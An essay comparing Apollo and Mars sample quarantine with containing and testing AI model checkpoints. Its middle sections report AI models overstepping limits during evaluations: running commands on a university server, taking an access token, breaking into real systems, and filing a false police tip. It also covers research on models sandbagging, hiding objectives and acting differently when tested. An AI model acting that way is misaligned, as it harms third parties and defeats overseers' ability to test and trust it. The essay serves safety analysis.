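The laboratory's technicians, who might touch the dust only by accident, faced much harsher terms than the two men who had breathed it. They had to agree that they would not break out if they were exposed, and that their families would not claim their bodies if they died. NASA also had vague plans for armed guards to seal the building, and perhaps for burying it under earth and concrete.

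Many of the staff dismissed the danger as absurd. The National Research Council found this attitude especially among the physical scientists, who thought the Moon was obviously sterile. They also knew that the crew had opened the capsule at sea, which made the precautions in Houston seem pointless. As a result, many breaches went unreported, so the table above gives a minimum count.

The council concluded that staff need a quarantine plan without obvious gaps and a full explanation of its purpose, not just orders to follow it. This matters more for a mission like Apollo than for a disease laboratory, where everyone knows the microbes are real.

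NASA's managers kept some of the failures they knew about from the public. They waited about ten hours before telling the press about Slezak, and concealed the quarantine of most of the 19 people isolated. Staff can still respond effectively to a breach that managers hide from the public, whereas nobody can isolate the people exposed by a torn glove if the technician doesn't report it. But outsiders who don't know about a breach have no reason to demand a better response.

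### The 2002 verdict and NASA's defence

In its 2002 report, the National Research Council wrote that the quarantine "would have to be judged a failure". The quarantine greatly complicated work on the samples, but a lethal lunar microbe would still have infected Earth in two places, the Pacific and Houston. Degroot, quoted by IFLScience, writes that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

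The council also credited NASA with accepting the need for planetary protection as soon as outside scientists raised it, consulting experts extensively, and sending samples to researchers within a few weeks, mostly without serious contamination. It called putting the mission and crew ahead of the quarantine "the imperative that had been handed to NASA". It blamed most of the difficulties on some poor management decisions, lack of time and rivalry between departments.

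NASA could also argue that it was weighing a real danger to three men against a very unlikely danger to everyone else. George Mueller had put the chance of bringing back something deadly at one in 100 million, but about 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. If "deadly" meant an organism that would kill everyone, that risk comes to 36 expected deaths, more than the crew of three. If it meant a disease that killed one person in 1,000, the figure falls to 0.036. Mueller's estimate therefore doesn't settle whether the crew should have come first, because that depends on how much harm an unknown organism would do.

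The council thought a rigorous quarantine should be possible for samples from Mars, because the mission would carry no astronauts and face no Cold War deadline. Degroot, however, doubts that any laboratory can reliably hold an unfamiliar microbe, and suggests that studying Martian life on Mars might be safer, though slower and more expensive. The Apollo record doesn't settle the disagreement, because NASA knowingly left gaps in its barrier, and the results are weak evidence of how a barrier without those gaps would perform.

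### A mission that can turn away

COSPAR now expects a team to turn its spacecraft away from Earth if the team cannot assure a safe return. NASA could not have done that with Apollo 11 in 1969 because three men were aboard, so once the spacecraft left the Moon, it was going to return to Earth whether or not the quarantine was ready.

The rule is useful only if someone has the chance to apply it. COSPAR's 2020 edition required reviews and approval before launch from Earth, before leaving Mars, and before committing to enter Earth's atmosphere. The last approval works best if the spacecraft stays on a course that misses Earth until controllers order a final correction. That way, if the container or radio fails, the spacecraft flies past Earth.

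Nobody has had to use the rule on a Mars sample. Under it, controllers might have to throw away a mission that cost billions of dollars because of one ambiguous reading from a seal. The council advised that the management structure should not let "operational expediency" overrule planetary protection. In April 1969 Sencer's committee did not ask for a postponement, which would have been a much smaller sacrifice.

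### When developers have to test a checkpoint

For AI models, the hold would run from the moment a checkpoint exists until somebody has tested it. Developers' published frameworks mostly specify when the tests must happen.

Some early frameworks tied testing to growth in computing power. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods), even during a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled.

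These intervals can cover most of a training run. In a 90-day run at a constant rate, the last fourfold increase takes the final 67 days, so a developer that tested a checkpoint on day 23 could meet that part of the rule without testing another until the run ended. With a doubling rule, the gap is 45 days. Later checkpoints are usually the most capable, so the longest gap in testing comes when surprises are most likely.

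Later documents rely more on events than on multiples of compute. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as systems used only internally if they can act on their own and substantially advance what AI can do. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers are to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose during development, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes its safety tests as "pre-deployment". If "deployment" means public release, a developer can meet a requirement for pre-deployment testing after its own staff have been using the model for weeks.

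These provisions govern when a checkpoint is tested but do not quarantine it, because they include little about what staff may connect it to while they wait. In the Apollo case, contact during the wait mattered most.

### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, twice as long as the Apollo quarantine. But they were working with the model during that time, whereas the astronauts were isolated from everyone outside. Staff may have run some evaluations before anyone else got access, so neither this period nor OpenAI's longer one with GPT-4 shows that the models were untested at the time.

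Waiting also reveals less about a checkpoint than it did about the astronauts. Three weeks of isolation was a test for them, because an infected man would probably have become ill in that time, unless the disease was unusually slow. If nobody runs a stored checkpoint, its developer knows no more about it on day 21 than on day 1. The length of a hold should therefore depend on how long the tests take, not on a fixed number of days.

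### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

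One of the pages had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip system marked the message as spam and never forwarded it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), though a note in Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". If the 7 October date is correct, the full delay was 81 days, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72.

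Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited software flaws, evaded restrictions on data or submitted forms it should not have. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that the company's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed.

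Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop, but it thinks that in the case of the police tip the model was only producing example content. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It acknowledges that training models to behave well is not yet enough by itself.

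That change is sensible because the original safeguard was a list of forbidden actions, and the model did something not on it. Cutting the connection also covers actions nobody thought to list.

### Which of the models were untested

The police tip came from an evaluated model, Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had been selling since October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) still compared a new small model with it. Haiku 4.5 had also passed one of the company's tests for misaligned behaviour, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. By the reasoning of COSPAR's categories, it would have been close to unrestricted, but it caused trouble because of what Anthropic had connected it to.

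Four earlier incidents are closer to the problem of an untested checkpoint. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model broke into real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a January 2026 case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

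| Incident | Model | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tested and on sale |
| Commands run on a university server | Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear |
| Access token taken from a state agency | Claude Mythos 5 | Unclear |
| Break-ins disclosed in July 2026 | Several, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model | In testing before release |
| Break-in of January 2026 | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | In testing before release |

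Even the models in the last two rows may have been through other evaluations first, so it isn't certain that any of these cases involved a completely untested checkpoint. But in each case, a barrier failed during the kind of work meant to reveal a hazard. The same outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the test systems connected. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products. This is standard practice in such tests, because the testers want to see what a model can do without those safeguards.

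A developer therefore has to keep a checkpoint contained during evaluation. The first serious test of its hacking skill may be the most dangerous thing anyone has yet done with it, so the test environment needs to be at least as secure as the storage.

Google has a similar record to Anthropic's. During a cybersecurity test in May 2026, its Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny notes that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached the company. Google says the model stopped each time.

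### Breaches found in the records

Slezak saw the dust on his hand at once, but Anthropic had to find its incidents by searching transcripts, the stored records of what its models had written and done. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and this led them to the January case about seven months after it happened.

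The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Nineteen days later the company discovered the police tip, which it regards as less severe.

The Houston laboratory never had such records. If a geologist tore a glove in 1969 and kept quiet, the evidence was gone, whereas a developer that stores complete transcripts can look for a breach months later, even if nobody reported it. But a record helps contain a breach only if somebody reads it in time. A false tip can still be corrected after 72 days, but if a model had copied its own weights to an outside server, a search that long afterward would show only that the developer had lost control of them.

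Outsiders still depend on the company to search its records and publish what it finds. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### A checkpoint starts inside the building

A Mars sample starts far from anyone it could harm, and engineers have the whole flight home to turn it away. A checkpoint is created on the developer's own computers, next to the company's code and other models, so the developer has no similar chance to turn it away before it arrives.

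A model may also have used tools before anyone saved it as a checkpoint. Many reinforcement learning tasks require a model to run code or operate other software, so the model that a developer plans to test next week may already have taken millions of actions in training. Anthropic's wider search included such training environments, which makes sense only if something could have gone wrong there too.

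For a checkpoint, breaking the chain of contact has to begin with the training run. A developer can have the model practise on copies of websites and on machines with no route to the internet. If the model needs something from outside, staff can fetch it and bring it in. Starting the hold only when the final file is saved would miss any contact during training, just as starting the Apollo quarantine at the laboratory door would have missed any contact on the way there.

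The other large difference favours the developer, who can delete a checkpoint in seconds. If it is one of the periodic saves, going back to the previous one may lose only a few hours of computing. Losing the finished model would be far more expensive, but a developer rarely has to choose between using it and destroying it. The developer can encrypt the file, disconnect the disk and decide later, whereas NASA could not leave three astronauts in a sealed capsule while it considered the filter.

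Deleting a checkpoint has limits that abandoning a sample in space does not. It works only if the developer knows where every copy is, including backups and any that an intruder has taken. It also can't undo what the model has already done. Deleting Haiku 4.5 on 19 July, for example, would not have removed the tip from the police records. A developer that destroys a misbehaving checkpoint also loses the best means of finding out why it misbehaved, so keeping an encrypted copy on a disconnected disk will often be better.

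## Testing for a hazard nobody can specify

Quarantine gave the Houston laboratory time to find out whether the lunar material was dangerous. Its biologists had to look for an organism that nobody could describe, so they exposed many kinds of plants and animals to moon dust and watched for anything unusual.

NASA's *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program*, a set of slides by former laboratory staff, lists the assumptions behind the tests. The planners assumed that the Moon had hazardous microbes that could multiply, and that they would recognise a hazard by ordinary signs of disease or by a disturbance of the test organisms' ecology. They left out species with little background data, since without a baseline nobody could tell whether a reaction was abnormal. Leaving them out was sensible, but it meant the tests could not reveal harm to poorly studied species, which make up most of the species on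 Earth.

### Why the quarantine lasted 21 days

The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination chose a 21-day quarantine for the astronauts by analogy with diseases on Earth. Within that time, most microbes that can infect a host cause visible symptoms, and most of those that cause epidemics spread to another host. Doctors took the crew's temperature and pulse every day, collected specimens on the 12th and 18th days after they left the Moon, and gave them a full examination on the 21st. NASA had also isolated the Apollo 11 crew before launch, partly so that nobody would mistake an ordinary infection for a lunar one.

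The exceptions include serious diseases such as rabies, which usually takes one to three months to cause symptoms, and leprosy, which takes years. There was also little reason to expect a microbe that had never been exposed to humans to cause symptoms in the same time as microbes that had evolved with us.

The rocks had a separate schedule. According to NASA, the biologists designed every test to finish within 30 days, or 60 if they found many microbes in the samples.

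### Moon dust for ferns, oysters and cockroaches

*Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*, by Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues, reports that staff exposed 35 plant species to material from the first two landings. Over four missions, they also exposed 15 animal species, from single-celled organisms to guinea pigs. Each investigation used about 500 grams of lunar material.

| Test system | Exposure | Result |
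|---|---|---|
| Fern spores | Germinated on lunar material in a mineral gel | Several times the mass, and greener than with basalt from Earth |
| Paramecia | Dust in their water | Divided more slowly at first, then recovered within five days |
| Cockroaches, houseflies and wax moths | Dust in their food | No unexplained changes |
| Oysters | Dust in their water, or through a hole drilled in the shell | Many deaths on two of three missions, in all groups |
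| Mice | Injections under the skin or into the abdomen | No infection, but lasting mild irritation |
| Cell cultures, fertilised eggs and newborn mice | Fluid from a suspension of dust | No sign of a virus |
| Culture media | Dust, at four temperatures and in three gas mixtures | No growth |

The controls made these results possible to interpret. Some organisms got no dust, and others got powdered basalt from Earth. According to *NASA Fed Apollo 11 Moon Rocks to Cockroaches*, scientists also baked half of the lunar dust to sterilise it. They would have suspected something alive if only the unbaked dust had made the animals ill, and the minerals if both halves had. The comparison was not perfect, because heat also destroys some poisons. The virologists infected their cell cultures with known viruses to check that the cultures would react.

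StarDate reports that scientists watched the Apollo 11 animals for four weeks and found those exposed to lunar material no worse off than the controls. Large numbers of oysters died during the Apollo 11 and 14 tests, but the deaths did not correlate with exposure. Without controls, they might have caused a panic. All the oysters stayed healthy during the Apollo 12 tests. Spilled bleach killed some of the fish.

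The tests were meant to detect harm, but many of the plants unexpectedly did better with moon dust. Lettuce seedlings thrived, and tobacco cells accumulated about 30% more chlorophyll than untreated ones. Taylor and colleagues found no link to any infection and concluded that the plants were using the dust for nutrients.

One Apollo 11 result was never explained. Biologists put material from the two core tubes, which had sampled below the surface, into a culture medium. When they added bacteria to an extract of that medium, every species they tried died. They could not reproduce the effect with individual samples from other parts of the cores, under somewhat different conditions. The cause might have been a mineral in one part of the core or a mistake in preparing the mixture. A lunar organism is an unlikely cause because nothing had grown in the extract itself, but the tests could not identify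 what killed the bacteria.

### The bacterium in the Surveyor 3 camera

Apollo 12 brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had stood on the Moon for 31 months. In January 1970 microbiologists in Houston began taking 33 samples from 11 places in the camera. One sample, a piece of insulating foam, produced a colony of *Streptococcus mitis*, a bacterium common in the human mouth and throat.

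Mitchell and Ellis (1972) examined each step in the camera's retrieval for possible contamination, from the astronauts' handling to the laboratory work. The foam seemed to offer strong evidence of survival because it lay between two aluminium plates, where a technician could reach it only with long, curved forceps. The story that a bacterium had lived through more than two years on the Moon spread widely and still circulates.

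*A Microbe on the Moon?* (Rummel, Allton and Morrison, 2023) reviews film of the sampling. The technicians wore short sleeves, and their loose shirts hung just above bench level. Near the end, one of them leaned into the cabinet and looked closely at the far side of the camera, probably breathing on it. Someone then turned the camera round and took the foam samples from that side. These were the last samples, so nobody tested the neighbouring surfaces afterwards.

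The team had a spare camera that had stayed on Earth for comparison, and it carried small numbers of other microbes but no *S. mitis*. They lacked a negative control, a sterile object put through the same procedure. If such a control had shown that the technicians contaminated 3% of clean samples, the chance of at least one false positive among 33 would have been 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%.

Other evidence also suggested contamination by people. Routine tests had found *S. mitis* in the crew, and the camera had travelled home in a zipped pack, not a sealed container. *S. mitis* does not form spores, and the camera probably reached about 70°C on the Moon. None of this proves contamination, which Morrison calls a "very real" possibility, but a single positive result from such a loose procedure is very poor evidence that anything survived.

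For Mars, Rummel and colleagues want an inventory of the microbes on a spacecraft before it leaves, so that scientists can recognise any carried from Earth. They also favour robotic sampling, because people could contaminate the sample with their breath.

### Looking for life before looking for harm

COSPAR requires restricted samples to be tested or sterilised before distribution. In a note to that rule, it concedes that universal biohazard testing "might not be credible" until scientists have looked for evidence of life in the sample. They could design more realistic tests once they had a Martian organism to study.

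A biohazard test depends on a guess about how the organism might do harm. If an exposed mouse stays healthy, the organism may be harmless, or it may infect only plants, need salt water, or grow too slowly to cause harm within a month. Testing more species makes each of these hazards less likely to be missed, but no laboratory can test enough species to represent the whole biosphere. The same note raises a similar doubt about sterilisation, since a process proven on Earth's toughest spores may not kill something with a different chemistry.

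Kminek, Benardini and colleagues worked out an alternative in the *COSPAR Sample Safety Assessment Framework* (2022). Their working group had intended to judge whether Mars samples could harm Earth. The group concluded that nobody can reliably predict what a species will do in a new environment, even when the species comes from Earth. It therefore narrowed the question to whether scientists can exclude the presence of Martian life in the samples. The procedure runs as follows:

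1. Assume that the samples contain Martian life. Scientists looking for life usually start from the opposite assumption and demand strong evidence before they abandon it.
2. Choose subsamples that represent the whole collection, because testing all of it would use up the rock.
3. Run a set sequence of tests for organisms that replicate, biological agents that cannot replicate by themselves, and biologically active molecules.
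4. Combine the results with earlier knowledge, using Bayesian statistics, to update the probability that life is present.
5. Compare that probability with a level of assurance agreed beforehand. If the team cannot exclude life, it begins a "Hold and Critical Review", in which the samples stay contained while experts decide what to do.

The group did not set the level of assurance. It also wanted a trial of the whole procedure on similar material from Earth.

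A team assembled by NASA and the European Space Agency has since turned the framework into a three-step proposal, which *Mars sample return campaign* describes. First, scientists measure how much the rock varies within and between tubes to determine how many subsamples they need. Second, they compare its organic molecules with an "abiotic baseline", the mixture that chemistry would produce without life. Third, and only if something looks biological, they ask how old it is and which planet it came from.

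The second step works because life is selective about the molecules it uses. Organisms on Earth build their proteins mainly from 20 amino acids, while some meteorites contain more than 70. A sample with large amounts of a few related molecules, and little of the others that nonliving chemistry would make with them, would look suspicious even if the molecules were unfamiliar. *The abiotic background as a central component of a Sample Safety Assessment* (Teece, Beaty and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach partly because it uses little rock. It also calls for more research on the Martian baseline and on how faint a signal the instruments can detect.

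The third step considers age, because fossils cannot infect anyone. Long-chain molecules break up and lose their reactive parts over time, so intact ones would suggest recent life. The team would read any genetic material directly to tell Martian molecules from Earth's. The usual laboratory method first copies DNA many times, but this can also multiply a trace of contamination, and it works only if Martian life uses the same genetic alphabet as ours.

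The team is more modest about what tests can prove than the designers of the Apollo tests were. It found no practical test, or series of tests, that could rule out extraterrestrial microbes, and no definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry was alive. If the evidence points to recent Martian life, the team would therefore presume a hazard and keep the sample contained. The method still depends on Martian life being based on carbon, and it could miss life that is too sparse to detect. Even so, looking for life first seems better than starting with animal tests, because a healthy mouse settles very little, while convincing evidence that a sample contains no life would settle every question about infection.

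### What a clean result can prove

Statisticians have a simple rule for tests in which nothing goes wrong. If the chance of a harmful event in one trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that expression equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n

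After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is still about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

Taylor and colleagues examined 48 lunar samples from six landing sites, from depths of up to 297 centimetres, and grew nothing from any. By this rule, up to about 6% of comparable samples might still have contained something that would grow in the laboratory's cultures.

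Even that figure is too optimistic, because the rule holds only if the trials are independent, they resemble the exposures that matter later, and testers notice the harmful event if it happens. The last condition is the hardest to meet for rock, because most microbes on Earth do not grow readily in a laboratory. If the Houston cultures would have revealed only one lunar organism in 100, the bound would be a hundred times higher, or 600%, which rules nothing out.

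The assumption that tests are independent also fails. Staff pooled lunar material for the animal tests, so injecting ten mice from one pool is closer to testing the Moon once than ten times. Clumped cells cause a similar problem. If a team tests 5% of a rock core with 60 cells scattered evenly through it, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If all 60 cells sit together in one crack, the chance is about 5%.

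Bayesian statistics let scientists combine test results with what they already knew, so they can reach a low probability without millions of trials. The result then depends on the starting estimate and on how often the tests miss life. If a team thinks there is a 1% chance of life in a sample, and its tests would miss life 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. To get down to one in a million, the tests could miss life only once in 10,000 times. Four different tests that each miss life 10% of the time would together reach that rate only if their errors were unrelated. The errors could be related because a cell too deep in the rock for one instrument to detect may well be too deep for the other three.

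Three million trials are feasible for an AI model. If each one takes an hour, 10,000 copies working in parallel would finish in twelve and a half days. Short questions would take far less time. But the one-in-a-million bound is less reassuring than it would be for a space mission, because a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still cause 100 harmful events daily at that rate.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues describe a method that partly avoids the need for so many trials. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny, and then studied how the highest probabilities grew as they added questions. This let them predict behaviour across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The forecast still depends on the test questions resembling those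 that people will ask, and they may not resemble questions chosen deliberately by someone looking for a way to misuse the model.

### Evaluating a model for dangerous abilities

Developers who test a checkpoint usually start with a list of harms. Common ones are helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into computer networks, and doing AI research with little supervision. Some evaluations are exam questions, and others are long tasks that the model does with software tools. In an "uplift" trial, testers compare how far one group of volunteers gets using the model with how far another gets using only ordinary sources.

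This approach has the same limitation as NASA's, because testers are most likely to find the harms they thought of. Open-ended probing, usually called red teaming, finds some of the others. A tester tries to provoke behaviour nobody planned for and follows up anything odd.

Testing general ability comes closest to COSPAR's idea of looking for life first. A model that cannot carry out any long task cannot carry out a long attack by itself, whatever the target. Developers could once clear many models this way. The newest large models are too capable for that, so testers have to examine each harm separately.

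### The gap between a score and an ability

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers call the effort to bring it out "elicitation". They can rephrase the request, supply better tools, allow more time, remove the model's refusals or train it further on similar tasks.

Repeated attempts make a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of at least one.

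In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had seven models attack simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to take over completely. Raising the computation limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The best model averaged 9.8 steps at the lower limit, while the best single run in the study reached 22. The lower-limit average alone would have badly understated what these models could do. Getting more out of them took money but no particular skill.

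Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The copies still fell short of o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level. This is stronger evidence of safety than a low score from the ordinary model, because the researchers had tried to do what a malicious user would do. The test does not cover training methods that someone invents later.

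A harder case is a model that underperforms on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to hide part of their ability, and another team tried to pick them out from a mixed group but could not do so reliably. Further training recovered the hidden ability, even with a single correct example of the task, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so improvement was poor evidence that a model had been sandbagging. Training was still a good way to find out what a model could do, which matters more when deciding how to contain a checkpoint.

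Scores can also be too high. METR tested a model from early 2025 on 18 real software tasks and checked the results automatically and by hand. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was fit to use without further work. The gap between score and ability therefore depends on the task and the testers' effort, and no single correction factor will convert one into the other. A developer can at least report how hard its testers tried and leave a margin below any danger threshold. If hacking results, for example, are still improving when the testers run out of money, the margin for hacking should be larger.

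### Running the model is an exposure

Scientists can scan a sealed tube of Mars rock without letting anything out, but testers can learn only a little about a checkpoint's abilities without running it. More realistic tests also let the model affect more. A question-and-answer test needs no tools, while a misconfigured hacking test can expose other people's computers, as Anthropic's incidents showed.

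Developers can reduce this problem by testing in stages. They could first question the checkpoint on a machine with no connections, then give it tools in a sealed environment, and grant wider access only if the earlier results justify it. A surprisingly high score in the first stage would be a reason to strengthen containment before the second. The Mars proposal follows a similar order, with more intrusive work reserved for samples that have already shown something suspicious.

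Unlike rock, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. This undermines the 3/n rule however many trials are run. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, three million recognisable tests will all come out clean and provide almost no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The problem is worse for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do, because further training can often bring out an ability that the model did not show.

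### Exact copies and visible internals

AI testers have some advantages over the Houston biologists. A checkpoint can be copied exactly, so testing does not use it up. When the Apollo 11 core mixture killed bacteria, nobody could repeat the test on exactly the same material under the same conditions. A developer that gets a strange result can reload the same weights, restore the same starting conditions and try again. It can then change one thing at a time, such as a tool or a sentence in the instructions, and see whether the result changes.

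Copies also make proper controls easy to run. Testers can run the new checkpoint and its predecessor on the same tasks, or compare copies with and without a safeguard. Several outside teams could examine the same model at once, which would expose mistakes like those in the Surveyor film. Sending each team a copy of the weights would weaken the containment, but the teams could instead work on the developer's secured machines.

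Researchers can also read every intermediate number a model computes as it runs, and alter some of them to see how the output changes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

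That result supports giving testers more than chat access, but it does not show that inspecting the weights alone was enough, because the successful teams could also search the training data. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, methods that read a model's internal activity looked more promising than methods that relied only on its answers, but the team that trained the models could still mislead simple versions of the internal methods. Researchers can record every number in a model far more easily than they can interpret them.

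## Releasing, sterilising or continuing to hold

The tests in Houston could justify releasing the astronauts and rocks only if someone had decided beforehand which results would be good enough. The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination's *Quarantine Schemes for Manned Lunar Missions*, written before the first landing, sets out how quarantine would end for each possible result.

| Result | Exit |
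|---|---|
| Astronauts healthy after about 21 days | Release |
| Astronaut ill from a known cause that is non-infectious or comes from Earth | Release |
| Astronaut ill, cause unknown | Possibly a longer quarantine |
| No organism in the samples and no harm to the test species | Release |
| An organism that biologists identify as harmless and from Earth | Release |
| Harm that sterilised dust causes too, and no organism | Release once the biologists have shown that the cause is chemical |
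| An organism of unknown origin, or harm that chemistry does not explain | More tests, with only sterilised or conditional release in the meantime |

Under a conditional release, selected laboratories could study unsterilised material behind their own barriers, or visiting scientists could work on it in Houston. The committee listed safeguards against falsely detecting a lunar pathogen, but made no similar list for missing a real one.

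### Free before the tests were finished

On 10 August 1969 the committee reviewed the first results from Apollo 11. Nobody in quarantine, including the technicians exposed by the laboratory's leaks, had shown any sign of illness. As *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts, the committee agreed to release everyone at 1 a.m. on 11 August, a day earlier than planned. The astronauts left even earlier, at nine in the evening on 10 August.

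The rocks stayed in quarantine for another 33 days. The committee cleared them for release at noon on 12 September, after the plant, animal and culture tests had shown no hazard, and scientists came to Houston to collect their shares. Doctors were supposed to keep the astronauts under medical surveillance until then. But the astronauts, who had the heaviest exposure, had been released on the weakest evidence, and on 13 August they rode through huge crowds in New York and Chicago. If the test animals had started to die at the end of that month, surveillance would have come too late to contain anything the crew was carrying.

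### How the Moon became unrestricted

By January 1970, after two landings, the committee was ready to stop quarantining crews. It wanted to keep testing the samples behind barriers, partly because the barriers also kept the samples clean. The Space Science Board, which advised NASA on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences, considered the question in February. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the board agreed that future crews could skip quarantine unless their landing site was different enough to require it. Apollo 13's site was different enough, because it was in the highlands and the earlier crews had landed on the dark plains.

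Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon. NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because its crew was due to drill a deep core, whose material might differ from that near the surface. Tests on those samples were also negative, and NASA dropped the quarantine in April 1971. Taylor and colleagues report that staff then cut the biological tests to a third for Apollo 15. For the last two missions, they stopped using live animals and kept only animal cell cultures.

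COSPAR (2021) explains that in the 1970s the Apollo samples made the Moon look too dry for life, or even for the chemistry that precedes it. NASA dates the Moon's formal classification for unrestricted return to 1983. *Planetary Protection for the Study of Lunar Volatiles* (National Academies, 2020) describes how evidence of ice near the lunar poles later revived biological interest in the Moon. In 2008 COSPAR moved outbound lunar missions into Category II but did not change the return class.

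Under the board's 1970 reasoning, an icy polar crater is a new kind of site, and no Apollo crew sampled one. COSPAR's choice is still easy to defend, because the shadowed craters that hold the ice are far colder than −28°C, COSPAR's lower limit for replication.

### Heat and radiation for Mars samples

A Mars sample that fails its safety tests, or gets an ambiguous result, could still leave containment if sterilised first. *Planning Implications Related to Sterilization-Sensitive Science Investigations*, by Velbel, Cockell and colleagues, examines how sterilisation would affect the science. The American and European planetary protection officers gave the team three treatments to consider: dry heat at 180°C for three hours, dry heat at 250°C for 30 minutes, and gamma rays at a dose of one million grays (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram). The gamma dose is 40 times what kills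 most microbes and could take 3 to 20 days to deliver. Cultures of *Deinococcus radiodurans*, one of the most radiation-resistant organisms known, survive about a hundredth of that dose.

The arithmetic is the same as for baking a lander, with each tenfold cut in the number of organisms taking the same time:

S = N × 10^(−t/D)

N is the number of live organisms at the start, t is the length of the treatment, D is the time needed to cut the number of live organisms tenfold, and S is the expected number of survivors. Suppose a rock holds a million cells and the treatment lasts 12 times as long as D. S is then one-millionth. If the Martian organism is four times as hardy as the one used to measure D, the same treatment makes only three tenfold cuts and leaves 1,000 cells alive.

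Nobody can measure D for an undiscovered organism, so the case for sterilisation depends on chemistry. *Biological safety in the context of backward planetary protection* (Craven, Winters and colleagues, 2021) reports the conclusions of 20 to 30 specialists whom NASA invited to three workshops in 2019 and 2020. Heat and radiation work by breaking chemical bonds, and any life built from ordinary molecules needs such bonds to hold together. Treatments that destroy every known pathogen on Earth should therefore work on Martian life too. The group did not try to cover much more exotic life, and said it would be harder to predict what would kill it.

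This is a good argument that enough heat will destroy Martian life, but it doesn't establish how much is enough. Laboratory trials could reduce that uncertainty. The group wanted tests on hardy Earth organisms and on proteins. It would make sense to run some of these inside Mars-like rock, since Velbel and colleagues note that certain microbes in soil can survive steam sterilisation. A process that passed with a wide margin would be proven in the sense hospitals use. To prove that it works on Martian life, somebody would have to treat a Martian organism and then fail to grow it. When Velbel and colleagues wrote, the agencies had not approved a method.

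### What survives sterilisation

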